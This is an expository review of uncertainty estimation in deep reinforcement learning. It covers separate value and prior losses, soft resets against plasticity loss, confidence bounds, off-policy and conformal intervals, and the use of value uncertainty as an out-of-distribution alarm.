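With γ = 0.99, their standard deviation is 0.10 if successive inputs are a tenth of a length scale apart, and 0.88 if they are a full length scale apart. A shorter length scale therefore keeps more uncertainty in gaps but adds more noise to the reward. Similarly, *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a larger prior increases the initial spread but requires more experience and training to cancel.

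### Learning the value and its uncertainty separately

Diaz-Bone and colleagues' remedy is to divide f among three networks:

Q(s,a,z) = b(s,a) + c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z) + h(s,a,z)

The random index z selects one of several priors, as in an epistemic neural network. The base network b learns the mean value, the corrector c learns to cancel the prior, and h carries what remains of the prior back from later states. Each has its own loss:

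- **Mean:** [ r + γb(s′,a′) − b(s,a) ]²
- **Corrector:** [ c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z) ]²
- **Propagated residual:** [ γ(c + g + h)(s′,a′,z) − h(s,a,z) ]²

The update treats the terms at (s′,a′) as fixed. The usual TD loss is at most three times the sum of these three losses, and for sufficiently flexible networks, the solution that minimises all three also minimises the TD loss. But the TD loss depends only on the sum of the networks, so an error in one can cancel an opposite error in another. With separate losses, the target for b never includes the prior.

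In the corridor, c cancels g on all the recorded steps but not at the untried exit. If the standard deviation of c + g across values of z is 0.5 at that exit, h passes 0.45 back to s₂ and 0.405 to s₁, which is correct. But like UVU, the method misses uncertainty about noisy rewards, because c + g goes to zero once the agent has trained enough on a step.

The team tested the split on a simulated cart that must swing up a pole. They froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks for two million steps, using five length scales and three random seeds. They then chose 120 states by varying the pole's angular velocity from six starting positions, and averaged 16 runs of the policy from each state to get a reference value. To label the states, they estimated how densely the policy visited each region, called the top third familiar and the bottom third unfamiliar, and left out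 the middle third when computing AUROC.

Across the length scales, the split gave a higher AUROC and a higher correlation between uncertainty and true value error than ordinary TD learning did. Ordinary TD learning gave nearly the same uncertainty everywhere and slightly overestimated the values. With the split, uncertainty fell in states the policy often visited and stayed high elsewhere. Both versions used the same priors, so the improvement is good evidence for the split itself. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty would also be high in other kinds of unfamiliar state, because the labels, like the priors, relied on distances between states. Both versions also predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited regions.

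On a simulated running cheetah, which has 17 state variables compared with the cart's few, the split improved both measures only for length scales of 2.5 or more. Ordinary TD learning greatly overestimated values at short length scales, as we would expect if the leaked prior acts as noise.

### When networks stop adapting

An exploring agent's uncertainty keeps changing, because visiting a new place reduces the uncertainty there and leaves the largest uncertainty somewhere else. The network h and the policy that follows it must therefore keep adapting, but deep networks often get worse at this during training, a problem known as loss of plasticity.

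One sign of it is the share of dormant neurons. Diaz-Bone and colleagues counted a neuron as dormant if its average absolute activation was at most 5% of the average for its layer. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the number of dormant neurons grew as agents trained but stayed low in supervised learning. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input passes back no gradient, so training can't reactivate it. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that gradients were much weaker in a network with many dormant neurons. Increasing a network's size can make the problem worse. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense networks developed more dormant neurons and their gradients collapsed, while sparse networks of similar scale largely avoided both.

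Dormancy is an imperfect measure of plasticity loss. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the number of neurons counted as dormant depends on the chosen inputs and threshold. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is also unclear whether dormant neurons cause plasticity loss or merely accompany it.

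Diaz-Bone and colleagues counter the loss with soft resets, which move the parameters part of the way toward a fresh random starting point θ₀:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

They reset only h and the exploration policy, so the agent keeps what it has learned about the task's value. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, they tried five reset strengths from 0 to 0.75, with five runs each and a reset every 50,000 steps. Without resets, the share of dormant neurons grew, and exploration eventually stalled before the agent had visited the whole maze. With stronger resets, the agent covered more of the maze. However, a moderate strength reduced dormancy almost to zero and the agent still explored too little, so dormancy can't fully explain why exploration stalled.

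Both choices have drawbacks for measuring uncertainty. A network that has stopped adapting gives an estimate based on old data, while a reset replaces part of the estimate with random values until training corrects them. The team chose the reset schedule in advance. *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset* (Galashov, Titsias and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that estimates how fast the task is changing and adjusts how strongly it pulls the parameters toward their starting distribution.

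### Exploration with all three remedies

DEVOTE combines Fourier priors, separate losses and soft resets. One policy maximises b, the estimated task value. A second policy collects all the data and maximises

b(s,a) + β · average over z of [ |c + g| + h ]

after scaling b so that β = 1 can serve for every task. In DEVOTE, h learns from the absolute size of c + g instead of its signed value. Surprises at successive states then add up and can't cancel, which improved exploration. It also means that the bonus is not the standard deviation of Q. Like other bonuses that add up local uncertainty, it can exaggerate the uncertainty of long paths.

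The experiments compared DEVOTE with ordinary soft actor-critic, random network distillation, Thompson sampling with an ensemble and ReLU priors, and SOMBRL, which explores where a learned model of the environment is uncertain. All the methods used the same underlying actor-critic, with five runs per environment. In the first three environments, which gave no reward, the score was the share of positions or velocities the agent reached.

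| Environment | Length scale ℓ | DEVOTE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea, 50 by 50 | 1 | Matched the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | 1 | Highest coverage |
| Running cheetah | 7.5 | Highest coverage |
| Ant in a maze | 7.5 | Highest return |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 1 | Highest return |

In the last two environments, a simple reward first helped the agent learn a useful skill but then left it stuck short of the goal. The ant earned reward for moving toward a goal behind a wall, so it had to give up some of that reward to find the way around. The arm earned reward for lifting a cube, but the reward didn't indicate that the target was off to one side. DEVOTE reached both goals earlier than the baselines. Random network distillation was the only baseline that solved the ant's maze, but with the robot arm it covered fewer cube positions than ordinary soft actor-critic. SOMBRL beat soft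 actor-critic in all three reward-free environments but did worse than DEVOTE in the spiral maze and on the cheetah.

Removing the components one at a time showed that the importance of each depended on the environment. Separate losses helped in all three reward-free tasks. In the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, soft resets mattered most. On the cheetah, the Fourier prior and the separate losses mattered more. The choice of prior made little difference on Deep Sea, because each cell has its own input and almost any random function can distinguish the cells.

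The comparison somewhat favors DEVOTE because the researchers chose its length scale for each environment after measuring how well it explored with four values. They also changed SOMBRL to train its policy on real transitions instead of simulated ones, so the result doesn't show that model-free exploration is better in general.

The best length scales differed by a factor of 7.5, and the number of dimensions may partly explain why. The cheetah's prior takes 23 inputs, 17 for the state and six for the action. If each varied independently with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two random points would average 46. At that distance, the prior's correlation is 0.66 for ℓ = 7.5 and about one in ten billion for ℓ = 1. With the short length scale, learning to cancel the prior at one point would barely help the network cancel it elsewhere, so nearly every point would remain novel.

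Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantee that the uncertainty is calibrated or that exploration is efficient. Except on Deep Sea, their agents observed at most 31 numbers, such as positions and velocities, for which distance is a reasonable measure of similarity. It is often a poor measure for camera images, because a slight turn of the camera changes almost every pixel, while a traffic light turning red changes only a few. Measuring distance between learned features might help, but feature collapse could then give an unfamiliar scene nearly the same features as a familiar one.

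## How can an error bar on a value be checked or guaranteed?

The most direct check is to compare the network's estimate with a Monte Carlo estimate, which is the average return over many runs of the policy from the same state and first action. A tester can then compare the difference with the stated uncertainty, as Diaz-Bone and colleagues did for DEVOTE's value networks.

The average return is itself uncertain. If single returns have a standard deviation of 4, averaging 16 runs leaves a standard error of 4/√16 = 1, which is too large to reliably detect a value error of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 1,600 runs. The runs must also be long enough. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 100 steps leaves out 37% of the total weight on future rewards.

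The tester must also be able to return to the same state repeatedly. A simulator allows this but contains only the conditions its designers thought to build, and a hospital cannot treat the same patient 1,600 times from the same condition. The check is therefore unavailable in the unforeseen situations where a warning would matter most.

### Correlation, coverage and reward

One common way to score error bars is to measure the correlation between their size and the absolute error. This doesn't test whether the error bars are the right size, because multiplying them all by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. Even perfect error bars have a correlation below 1, because an uncertain estimate can be right by luck. For example, if half the errors come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half come from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and each error bar equals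 the correct standard deviation, the correlation is only 0.51.

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A 95% interval should contain it for 95% of the datasets that the agent might have collected, so a proper test trains the agent on many independent datasets. Checking many states of one trained agent is no substitute, because the errors in those states are correlated. In the corridor, an agent that is wrong about the untried exit is also wrong about going forward from s₁ and s₂. Average coverage can also hide failures. If the intervals always contain the true value in 95% of states and never do in the other 5%, overall coverage is still 95%, and the failures may all be in unfamiliar states.

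*Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) measured coverage, or how often 95% intervals for tabular Q-values contained the true value. Coverage reached 95% after about 50,000 observations with exact updates, but took about ten million with approximate updates, which suit larger state spaces. In one setting, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 1% of the time. The results also depended heavily on how often the exploration policy took each action.

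Many papers report only how much reward the agent earned. This is weaker evidence that the error bars are accurate, because exploration and offline learning can both succeed with error bars of the wrong size. An agent with a good uncertainty estimate can also score poorly if its policy network trains badly.

### Confidence bonuses

Some methods come with a proof that their intervals are wide enough. The simplest proofs use Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent observations lie in a range of width B, then with probability at least 1 − δ their average is within

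b = B √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of the true mean. For rewards between 0 and 1, 100 observations and δ = 0.05, b is 0.14.

A value also includes later rewards. If γ = 0.9, the return can be anywhere from 0 to 10, so B = 10 and b = 1.4. To make the bounds hold for all 400 pairs of 100 states and four actions at once, the agent divides δ by 400, which raises b only to 2.2. (An agent that chooses its own data needs a further correction, because N then depends on earlier results.) It then computes

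Q̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + b(s,a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q̃(s′,a′)

where r̂ and p̂ are the observed average reward and transition frequencies. If Q̃ is high enough at the next states, the bonus b makes it high enough at (s,a) too. Working backward, Q̃ is an upper bound on the best achievable value everywhere.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q̃ loses at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along its path. It therefore either does well or tries poorly known actions, whose bonuses then shrink. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) uses uncertainty that shrinks as 1/√N and proves a bound on total loss that grows at the slowest possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, after about S³A/(1 − γ) steps for S states and A actions. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, that is 40 million steps.

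A Bayesian guarantee averages over environments drawn from the prior, so it is weaker than one that holds with high probability in every environment. O'Donoghue proved a Bayesian guarantee for K-learning, in which the agent values an uncertain quantity X at τ log E[exp(X/τ)]. For a normal distribution with variance σ², this equals the mean plus a bonus of σ²/(2τ). When the quantities are independent, these bonuses add up like variances, so they don't exaggerate the uncertainty of long paths as sums of standard deviations do.

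EUBRL and the equation for Q̃ both use a model of the environment. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-based methods can use data as efficiently as possible in tabular problems, while standard Q-learning is less efficient in some of them. It remains open whether a model-free method can match model-based methods in all of these problems while still using less memory.

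Without a table, guarantees usually rest on a linear assumption. If the value is a weighted sum of d known features, Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w, the agent has only d unknown weights to learn. The bonus becomes

b(s,a) = β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over past observations, λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix, and β depends on the noise and the confidence level. With a separate feature for each state and action, the bonus is close to β/√N. With shared features, experience with one action also narrows the intervals for others. Suppose the agent has tried an action with features (1, 0) and another with features (0, 1) a hundred times each. An untried action with features (0.6, 0.8) then gets a bonus of about 0.1β, the same as if the agent had tried it a hundred times.

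But if the untried action's value doesn't follow the linear rule, the interval is narrow and wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that provably correct uncertainty estimates typically require either finite sets of states and actions or linear dynamics and rewards, neither of which describes a deep value network.

### Reweighting old episodes

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy π from episodes that a different behavior policy μ collected. Importance sampling does this without a value network. It multiplies each episode's return by

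W = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

where Πₜ means the product over all steps. Episodes that the target policy would produce more often get more weight, and the average weighted return is correct in expectation. Thomas and colleagues turned such estimates into a guaranteed lower bound on the value in 2015 by applying concentration inequalities, the family to which Hoeffding's belongs, as *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes.

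The cost can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose there are two actions, the behavior policy picks each half the time, and the target policy is deterministic. An episode of 20 steps matches the target policy with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all others get zero. The problem is much milder if the behavior policy usually takes the target's action:

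| Chance of taking the target's action | Episodes that match for all 20 steps | Weight of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 87 |
| 95% | 1 in 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 1 in 1.2 | 1.2 |

Suppose the target policy always earns a return of 1 and the data come from random actions. With a million episodes, there is a 39% chance that none match the target policy's actions. Every weighted return is then zero, so an interval based on their observed spread has zero width and is centered on 0 instead of 1. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this error by allowing for the largest possible weight, but it needs about 200 trillion episodes to give a 95% interval of ±0.1. Even someone who knew the exact variance would need about 400 million episodes.

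### Resampling whole episodes

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by learning the target policy's value function from the data. It works backward from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits a function to the targets r + Q̂(s′,a′), where Q̂ is the function fitted for the following step and a′ is the target policy's action.

Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, obtained intervals by resampling the dataset's K episodes. Many times over, they drew K episodes with replacement, repeated the evaluation and recorded how far the result moved from the original estimate. If the original estimate is 10 and the middle 90% of these changes run from −2 to +1, the 90% interval is 9 to 12. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because, if resampling can lower the estimate by 2, the original sample may have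 put the estimate 2 below the true value.

Resampling should use whole episodes, because steps within an episode depend on one another. As an extreme example, suppose each of ten episodes has 100 identical rewards, and that reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. The average reward has a standard error of 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, but resampling the 1,000 steps separately would give an estimate of about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03. In a small cliff-walking task, Hao and colleagues found that resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling steps gave an irregular and incorrect one.

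For linear value functions, they proved that coverage becomes correct as the data grow, and that no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance in the limit. The proof requires data that cover every direction in feature space. Without such data, the method can fail as it would in the corridor, where no resampled dataset contains the untried exit, so the results may all agree.

In the cliff-walking task, the 90% intervals were much narrower than importance-sampling intervals and almost as narrow as the ideal ones. Coverage was too low with ten episodes, and Hao and colleagues recommend more than 50. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the method also gave reasonable results with one in a simulator of sepsis treatment. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends the theory to non-linear functions. But *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points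 out that resampling intervals in general have no guarantee for a finite dataset.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a finite-sample guarantee for any predictor, however bad. The user sets aside calibration data and measures the predictor's absolute error on each example. With 99 errors, the 90th smallest becomes the half-width of the interval for a new case. If the new case and the 99 calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

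Reinforcement learning breaks exchangeability in two ways. Successive states in an episode resemble each other, so 100 of them may carry little more information than one. Changing the policy also changes which states and returns occur. In the corridor, an agent that always turns back at s₃ gets a return of 0 in every calibration episode. If the predictor outputs 0, every error is zero and the interval has zero width. If the agent then starts going forward and the exit gives a reward of 1, its return from s₁ is 0.81, which is outside the interval.

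Reweighting the calibration data can correct for a new policy if the old one sometimes took the same actions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) does this for contextual bandits, where decisions don't affect later ones, so each weight involves only one action. In longer problems, the weights must be multiplied over a whole episode, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the episode's length, as it does in importance sampling.

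Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, limit this cost by using only k observed steps at a time. They complete each return with a random draw from a learned return distribution:

G̃ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (drawn return from step k)

They then sample calibration segments with probabilities that depend on the k action ratios and on how common the starting state is in the test data. With k = 5 and data collected by choosing between two actions uniformly at random, the product of the ratios is at most 32, compared with about a million over 20 steps.

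The price is that the guarantee now depends on a learned prediction. For a target of 1 − α, coverage in the limit of unlimited calibration data is at least

1 − α − ½ × (average error in the weights) − √(2Lγᵏε)

where L is the highest density of the return distribution and ε is the error in the learned distribution at the worst state. Suppose the target is 90%, the weights are perfect, γ = 0.8, L = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The bound guarantees only 72% coverage for k = 1 and 79% for k = 5. Actual coverage may be higher, but ε is unknown in practice, and it may be largest in exactly the states where data are missing.

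In two simple environments, Gan and colleagues got close to 90% coverage for every k from 1 to 5, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles covered too little. However, the policy changes were small, with a largest single-step ratio of 1.5 in the two-state environment.

These intervals are also for the return of one run and not for its mean, so they can stay wide because of chance alone, however much data the agent has. The guarantee is an average over test states as well, and allows an interval to fail every time in a rare kind of state. (Conformal methods can also set alarm thresholds for changed transitions, which is a separate use.)

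### When linear values are not enough

On some problems, every method of this kind fails. In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assumed that the value function of every policy is exactly linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. These assumptions would make supervised learning easy, but they proved that estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can still require a number of samples proportional to (d/2)ᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

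Their example has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step, but the data include only the ordinary states. The first of two actions leads from every ordinary state to the next special state, and the second leads to the next ordinary state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for the first action, divided by √m. Because values are linear in the features and the m ordinary values are equal, the special state's value must be m/√m = √m times as large as each of them.

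The agent can use this rule to infer the special state's value without seeing it. But all the ordinary states one step earlier lead to that special state, so their value estimates share the same error, and the rule multiplies it by √m again. At the last step, each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with an unknown average r₀. At the first step, the special state's value is r₀ × m^(H/2).

With d = 8 and H = 10, m is 4 and the multiplier is 4⁵ = 1,024. The starting value is 0 when r₀ is 0, but rises to 1 when r₀ is 1/1,024. These two environments produce identical data except that the last reward is +1 50% of the time in the first and 50.05% of the time in the second. Telling them apart takes on the order of a million (1,024²) samples. With fewer samples, an interval that is reliable in both environments must usually contain both 0 and 1, whatever method produced it.

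Either of two stronger assumptions removes the exponential growth. The first is that the data resemble what the target policy would encounter. Wang and colleagues measure the mismatch at each step by a factor C, and their error bound contains the product of these factors. Over 20 steps, the product is 6.7 if every factor is 1.1, and about a million if every factor is 2.

The second condition, which Hao and colleagues' proof relies on, is policy completeness. It requires the Bellman equation to turn every linear function into another linear function, not just to have a linear solution. The example violates this condition. If x is the estimated value of the next special state and R is the reward in the current one, the targets are x for an ordinary state and R + x for the special state. These targets are linear only if R + x = √m·x, which holds only if x is already correct.

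Running the policy would also solve the problem. The rewards along the special states are deterministic, so a single episode from the start would return either 0 or 1 and settle the question. The theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on good features and broad data, but it concerns a worst case and doesn't show that ordinary tasks are this hard.

### Recent intervals for learned values

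Work from 2026 has extended confidence intervals to harder quantities, mostly in small or simple settings. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) constructs an interval for the best achievable long-run average reward, using data from a policy that need not be good. Near-ties between actions are the main obstacle. As in Q-learning, the higher of two similar estimates is too high on average. Its errors also aren't normally distributed, so the usual interval formulas fail.

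Lu and colleagues replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a softmax, a smooth approximation, and correct for errors in the estimated values. Their method doesn't need a nearly optimal policy. It does require finite sets of states and actions, and every policy must be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where a mistake is irreversible. They applied the method to bike repositioning and to AI agents that use tools.

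*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives intervals for quantities computed from learned return distributions, with coverage that becomes correct as the amount of data grows. The intervals are for the distribution the algorithm converges to with a given number of quantiles, which Gan and colleagues note may differ from the true return distribution. An interval can therefore have correct coverage for a quantity computed from the former but not for its true value. For Q-values, *Online Statistical Inference of Constant Sample-averaged Q-Learning* (2026) derives intervals for a version of Q-learning that averages several samples per update, and tests them on two numerical examples.

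*Online V-Learning with Adaptive Longitudinal Data* (2026) observes that several recent methods treat the data-generating process as fixed. An exploring agent changes that process by acting on its own estimates. Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, and an agent plays it once, stops if it gets 0, and plays once more if it gets 1. Its average observed reward is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. The expected estimate is therefore 0.375, below the true mean of 0.5, even though every reward was drawn fairly.

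## Can value uncertainty reveal an unfamiliar situation?

An uncertainty estimate used as an alarm doesn't have to be as accurate as one used for a confidence interval. Its values can be too high or too low, as long as they are higher in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. But the guarantees for confidence intervals assume that the environment still works as it did when the agent collected its data, so they don't apply in the cases an alarm is meant to detect.

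### What can change after training

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a situation as out-of-distribution (OOD) if any part of the loop between agent and environment departs from training. For a self-driving car, the changes might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Mud on the camera, or a street unlike any in training | The network receives an unusual s |
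| Dynamics | Ice on the road | The same s and a lead to a different s′ |
| Actuators | Worn brakes | The car carries out a weaker action than the agent chose |
| Reward | The owner now prefers a smooth ride to a fast one | The same behavior is worth more or less |

Worn brakes and ice look alike to the agent because in both cases a familiar command has an unfamiliar result. That result can also lead to an unusual observation. For example, a car that slides on ice may end up facing oncoming traffic.

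Some changes are harmless. A controller that balances a pole may cope well with slightly stronger gravity, and an alarm would then be a nuisance. Most experiments nevertheless label a state as abnormal based on the environment it came from, whether or not the agent can handle it.

### Building an alarm from a value network

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using the uncertainty of the agent's own value network, which avoids training a separate detector. They turned this into a complete classifier in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). With K value estimates, the score for the chosen action is their variance:

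U(s,a) = (1/K) Σₖ [ Qₖ(s,a) − Q̄(s,a) ]²

Here Q̄ is the average of the K estimates. The threshold comes from the scores on the training data:

c = mean(U) + standard deviation(U)

The alarm goes off when U(s,a) exceeds c, which is set one standard deviation above the mean training score. If training scores are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, c is 3 and 16% of ordinary steps set off the alarm, or about 32 steps in an episode of 200. Setting c two standard deviations above the mean would reduce this to 2.3%, but the detector would miss more abnormal states. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the training data alone can identify a good threshold.

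An entropy-based detector works the same way but uses the policy's entropy as its score. It suits actor-critic agents that have only one value network. It works only if training lowers entropy in the states the agent visits, which doesn't always happen.

### Moved goals and changed physics

The 2019 experiment used a 12-by-4 grid with a wall between its two halves. In training, the agent started on the left and had to reach a goal on the right. It received a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The researchers then swapped the two sides, so the goal appeared where it had never been during training.

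The experiment compared dropout with a network that had ten output heads on shared layers, with each head trained on a random fifth of the data. With the ten heads, uncertainty in the ordinary grid fell over 10,000 training episodes and was always lower than in the mirrored grid. Adding prior functions widened the gap. With dropout, and also with concrete dropout, uncertainty in the ordinary grid sometimes rose during training and at some points was higher than in the mirrored grid.

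For the 2020 classifier, Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal in stages. In training, the agent started in one of the five leftmost columns and the goal was in one of the five rightmost. Each new configuration moved the start range one column to the right and the goal range one column to the left. They also moved the landing pad in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land safely.

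The measure of performance was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of abnormal states that set off the alarm). On the grid, the resampled ensembles' scores ranged from 0.674, in the configuration closest to training, to 0.958, in a very different one. Concrete dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738, with no clear relation to the size of the change. On LunarLander, the best ensemble reached 0.903, while dropout never exceeded 0.484.

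The lowest ensemble score is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flags every state gets an F1 score of 0.67 if half the states are abnormal. But this configuration is also unfairly hard, because the test labels all of its episodes as abnormal even though many begin in a position that training could have produced. Four of its five start columns and four of its five goal columns can occur in training, so this is true of about 64% of the episodes.

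The ensemble's uncertainty also rose as the agent's return fell, which makes it more useful as a warning. Dropout's uncertainty decreased sharply between two configurations even though the return also fell between them.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and on Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole up. They then changed physical properties such as gravity, mass and length. For Pong, they corrupted the images instead. They compared dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, which switches off individual connections rather than whole units. The table gives AUROCs from repeated trials.

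| Change | Method | Best trial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, gravity 8 times as strong | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| CartPole, a quarter of the force | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, pole a tenth as long | Ensemble | 0.619 | 0.60 |
| Pong, strongest Gaussian noise | DropConnect | 0.828 | 0.815 |

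Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro present their best trials as the main results and put the averages in an appendix. The averages are the better guide, because nobody can identify the best detector before deployment without examples of the abnormal conditions. They also tested only versions of each task in which the agent failed, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the detectors would react to harmless changes. Ensembles did well on CartPole and poorly on Pendulum, but the two agents used different learning algorithms, so the difference in performance may not be due to the task.

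### Entropy in unfamiliar game levels

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested an entropy-based detector on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They trained 40 agents with PPO on four levels each and kept the eight that learned to get the maximum return. They then took the abnormal states from new levels.

The entropy of the final policies gave a median AUROC of 0.63, and individual agents ranged from 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors trained only on images from the familiar levels had medians between 0.65 and 0.69. The best detector had a median of 0.74 and used the entropy of the policy after only the first of its 150 updates.

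This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the method. After one update, a policy has had little chance to become less random in familiar levels, so its entropy probably reflects differences in how the levels look. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network starts with general image features and later concentrates on those that matter for the task, which may be less useful for recognising a new level.

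### When the observations are pure noise

Charpentier and colleagues proposed four requirements for uncertainty in reinforcement learning. An agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment, and after training it should be higher in environments very different from that one. An agent that samples its actions from epistemic uncertainty should learn from fewer trials than one that samples from aleatoric uncertainty, and should cope better with changed environments.

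They added four methods to a deep Q-network: dropout, an ensemble of 80 networks, deep kernel learning and an evidential network. Deep kernel learning uses a network to turn the state into features and a Gaussian process to predict values from those features. Its variance returns to the prior level far from the features it has learned. The evidential network estimates how common a state's features were in training and converts this into an evidence count n. It then combines a prior with its prediction:

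(n₀ × prior + n × prediction) / (n₀ + n)

With n₀ = 1, the prior gets 1% of the weight when n = 99 and 99% when n = 0.01.

The main detection test replaced every observation with random noise in CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, a two-link robot arm. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Only the evidential network's uncertainty fell during training.

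This test was easy because a simple limit on the pole's angle would catch most of the noise observations. A CartPole episode ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees, and 79% of the noise observations show a larger tilt. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a method can detect subtler changes, though failing it is a bad sign.

The two successful methods check whether the current state has familiar features. Like random network distillation, they don't carry uncertainty back from later states, so they don't measure value uncertainty. The results therefore support using novelty, but not value uncertainty, to detect strange observations.

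The team also made smaller changes to the observations, actions and dynamics. Changed actions were the hardest to detect. When the dynamics changed, all the agents still earned high rewards if they sampled from their epistemic uncertainty, so an alarm may have been unnecessary.

Ensembles did much worse here than in the moved-goal experiments, but the reason is unclear because the two studies differed in several ways. Sedlmeier and colleagues used heads on shared layers, in some cases with prior functions, while Charpentier and colleagues used separate networks with a different loss. The abnormal conditions also differed.

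### Tests from 2026

The evidential network's success doesn't seem to carry over to photographs. *probly* (2026) tested uncertainty methods on classifiers trained on ImageNet, using other image collections as the unfamiliar data. Evidential models, including the type that Charpentier and colleagues adapted, were among the worst.

The closest recent test of value uncertainty as an alarm is *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026), which trains an agent to control generators, batteries and other equipment in an electricity network. Several value networks, each run repeatedly with dropout, predict the distribution of returns. The uncertainty score is the variance of each predicted quantile across these runs, averaged over the quantiles. When the score is too high, a slower program takes over and uses a physical model of the electricity network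 to choose a safe action.

Zhang sets the threshold using held-out states in which the agent did clearly worse than a reference policy. If the designer accepts missing 5% of these bad states, the threshold is the score that 95% of them exceed. This ties the alarm to poor performance rather than novelty, but it doesn't limit false alarms. Suppose scores are normally distributed in both good and bad states, with means of 0 and 1 respectively and a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.76, similar to that of the best entropy detector on CoinRun. Catching 95% of the bad states would require a threshold of −0.64, which 74% of the good states also exceed, so the slower program would be in control most of the time.

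The test conditions included noisy sensors, false readings from an attacker, sudden increases in demand and losses of solar power. Uncertainty rose strongly when the sensor noise was large, but only mildly in conditions close to those in training. The method also trains the value networks to give different estimates for recorded states and actions. This keeps the networks from becoming identical, but it can raise uncertainty in familiar states, where uncertainty should be low.

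*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of abnormality in LunarLander. Several detectors recognised corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. The benchmark's ensemble predicts the next state instead of the value, so these results don't show how well value disagreement would have done.

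### What a perfect estimate would miss

Better estimates would not solve all these problems. Even if an agent could compute the exact posterior over values given its training data, its uncertainty would still be about returns, and a situation can be new without making the return uncertain.

A delivery robot might earn a reward of 1 for dropping off its parcel and nothing afterwards. After the delivery, the remaining return is 0 in every environment the robot considers possible. If it then rolls onto a motorway for the first time, the correct value uncertainty is still zero, even though the place is dangerous and completely unfamiliar.

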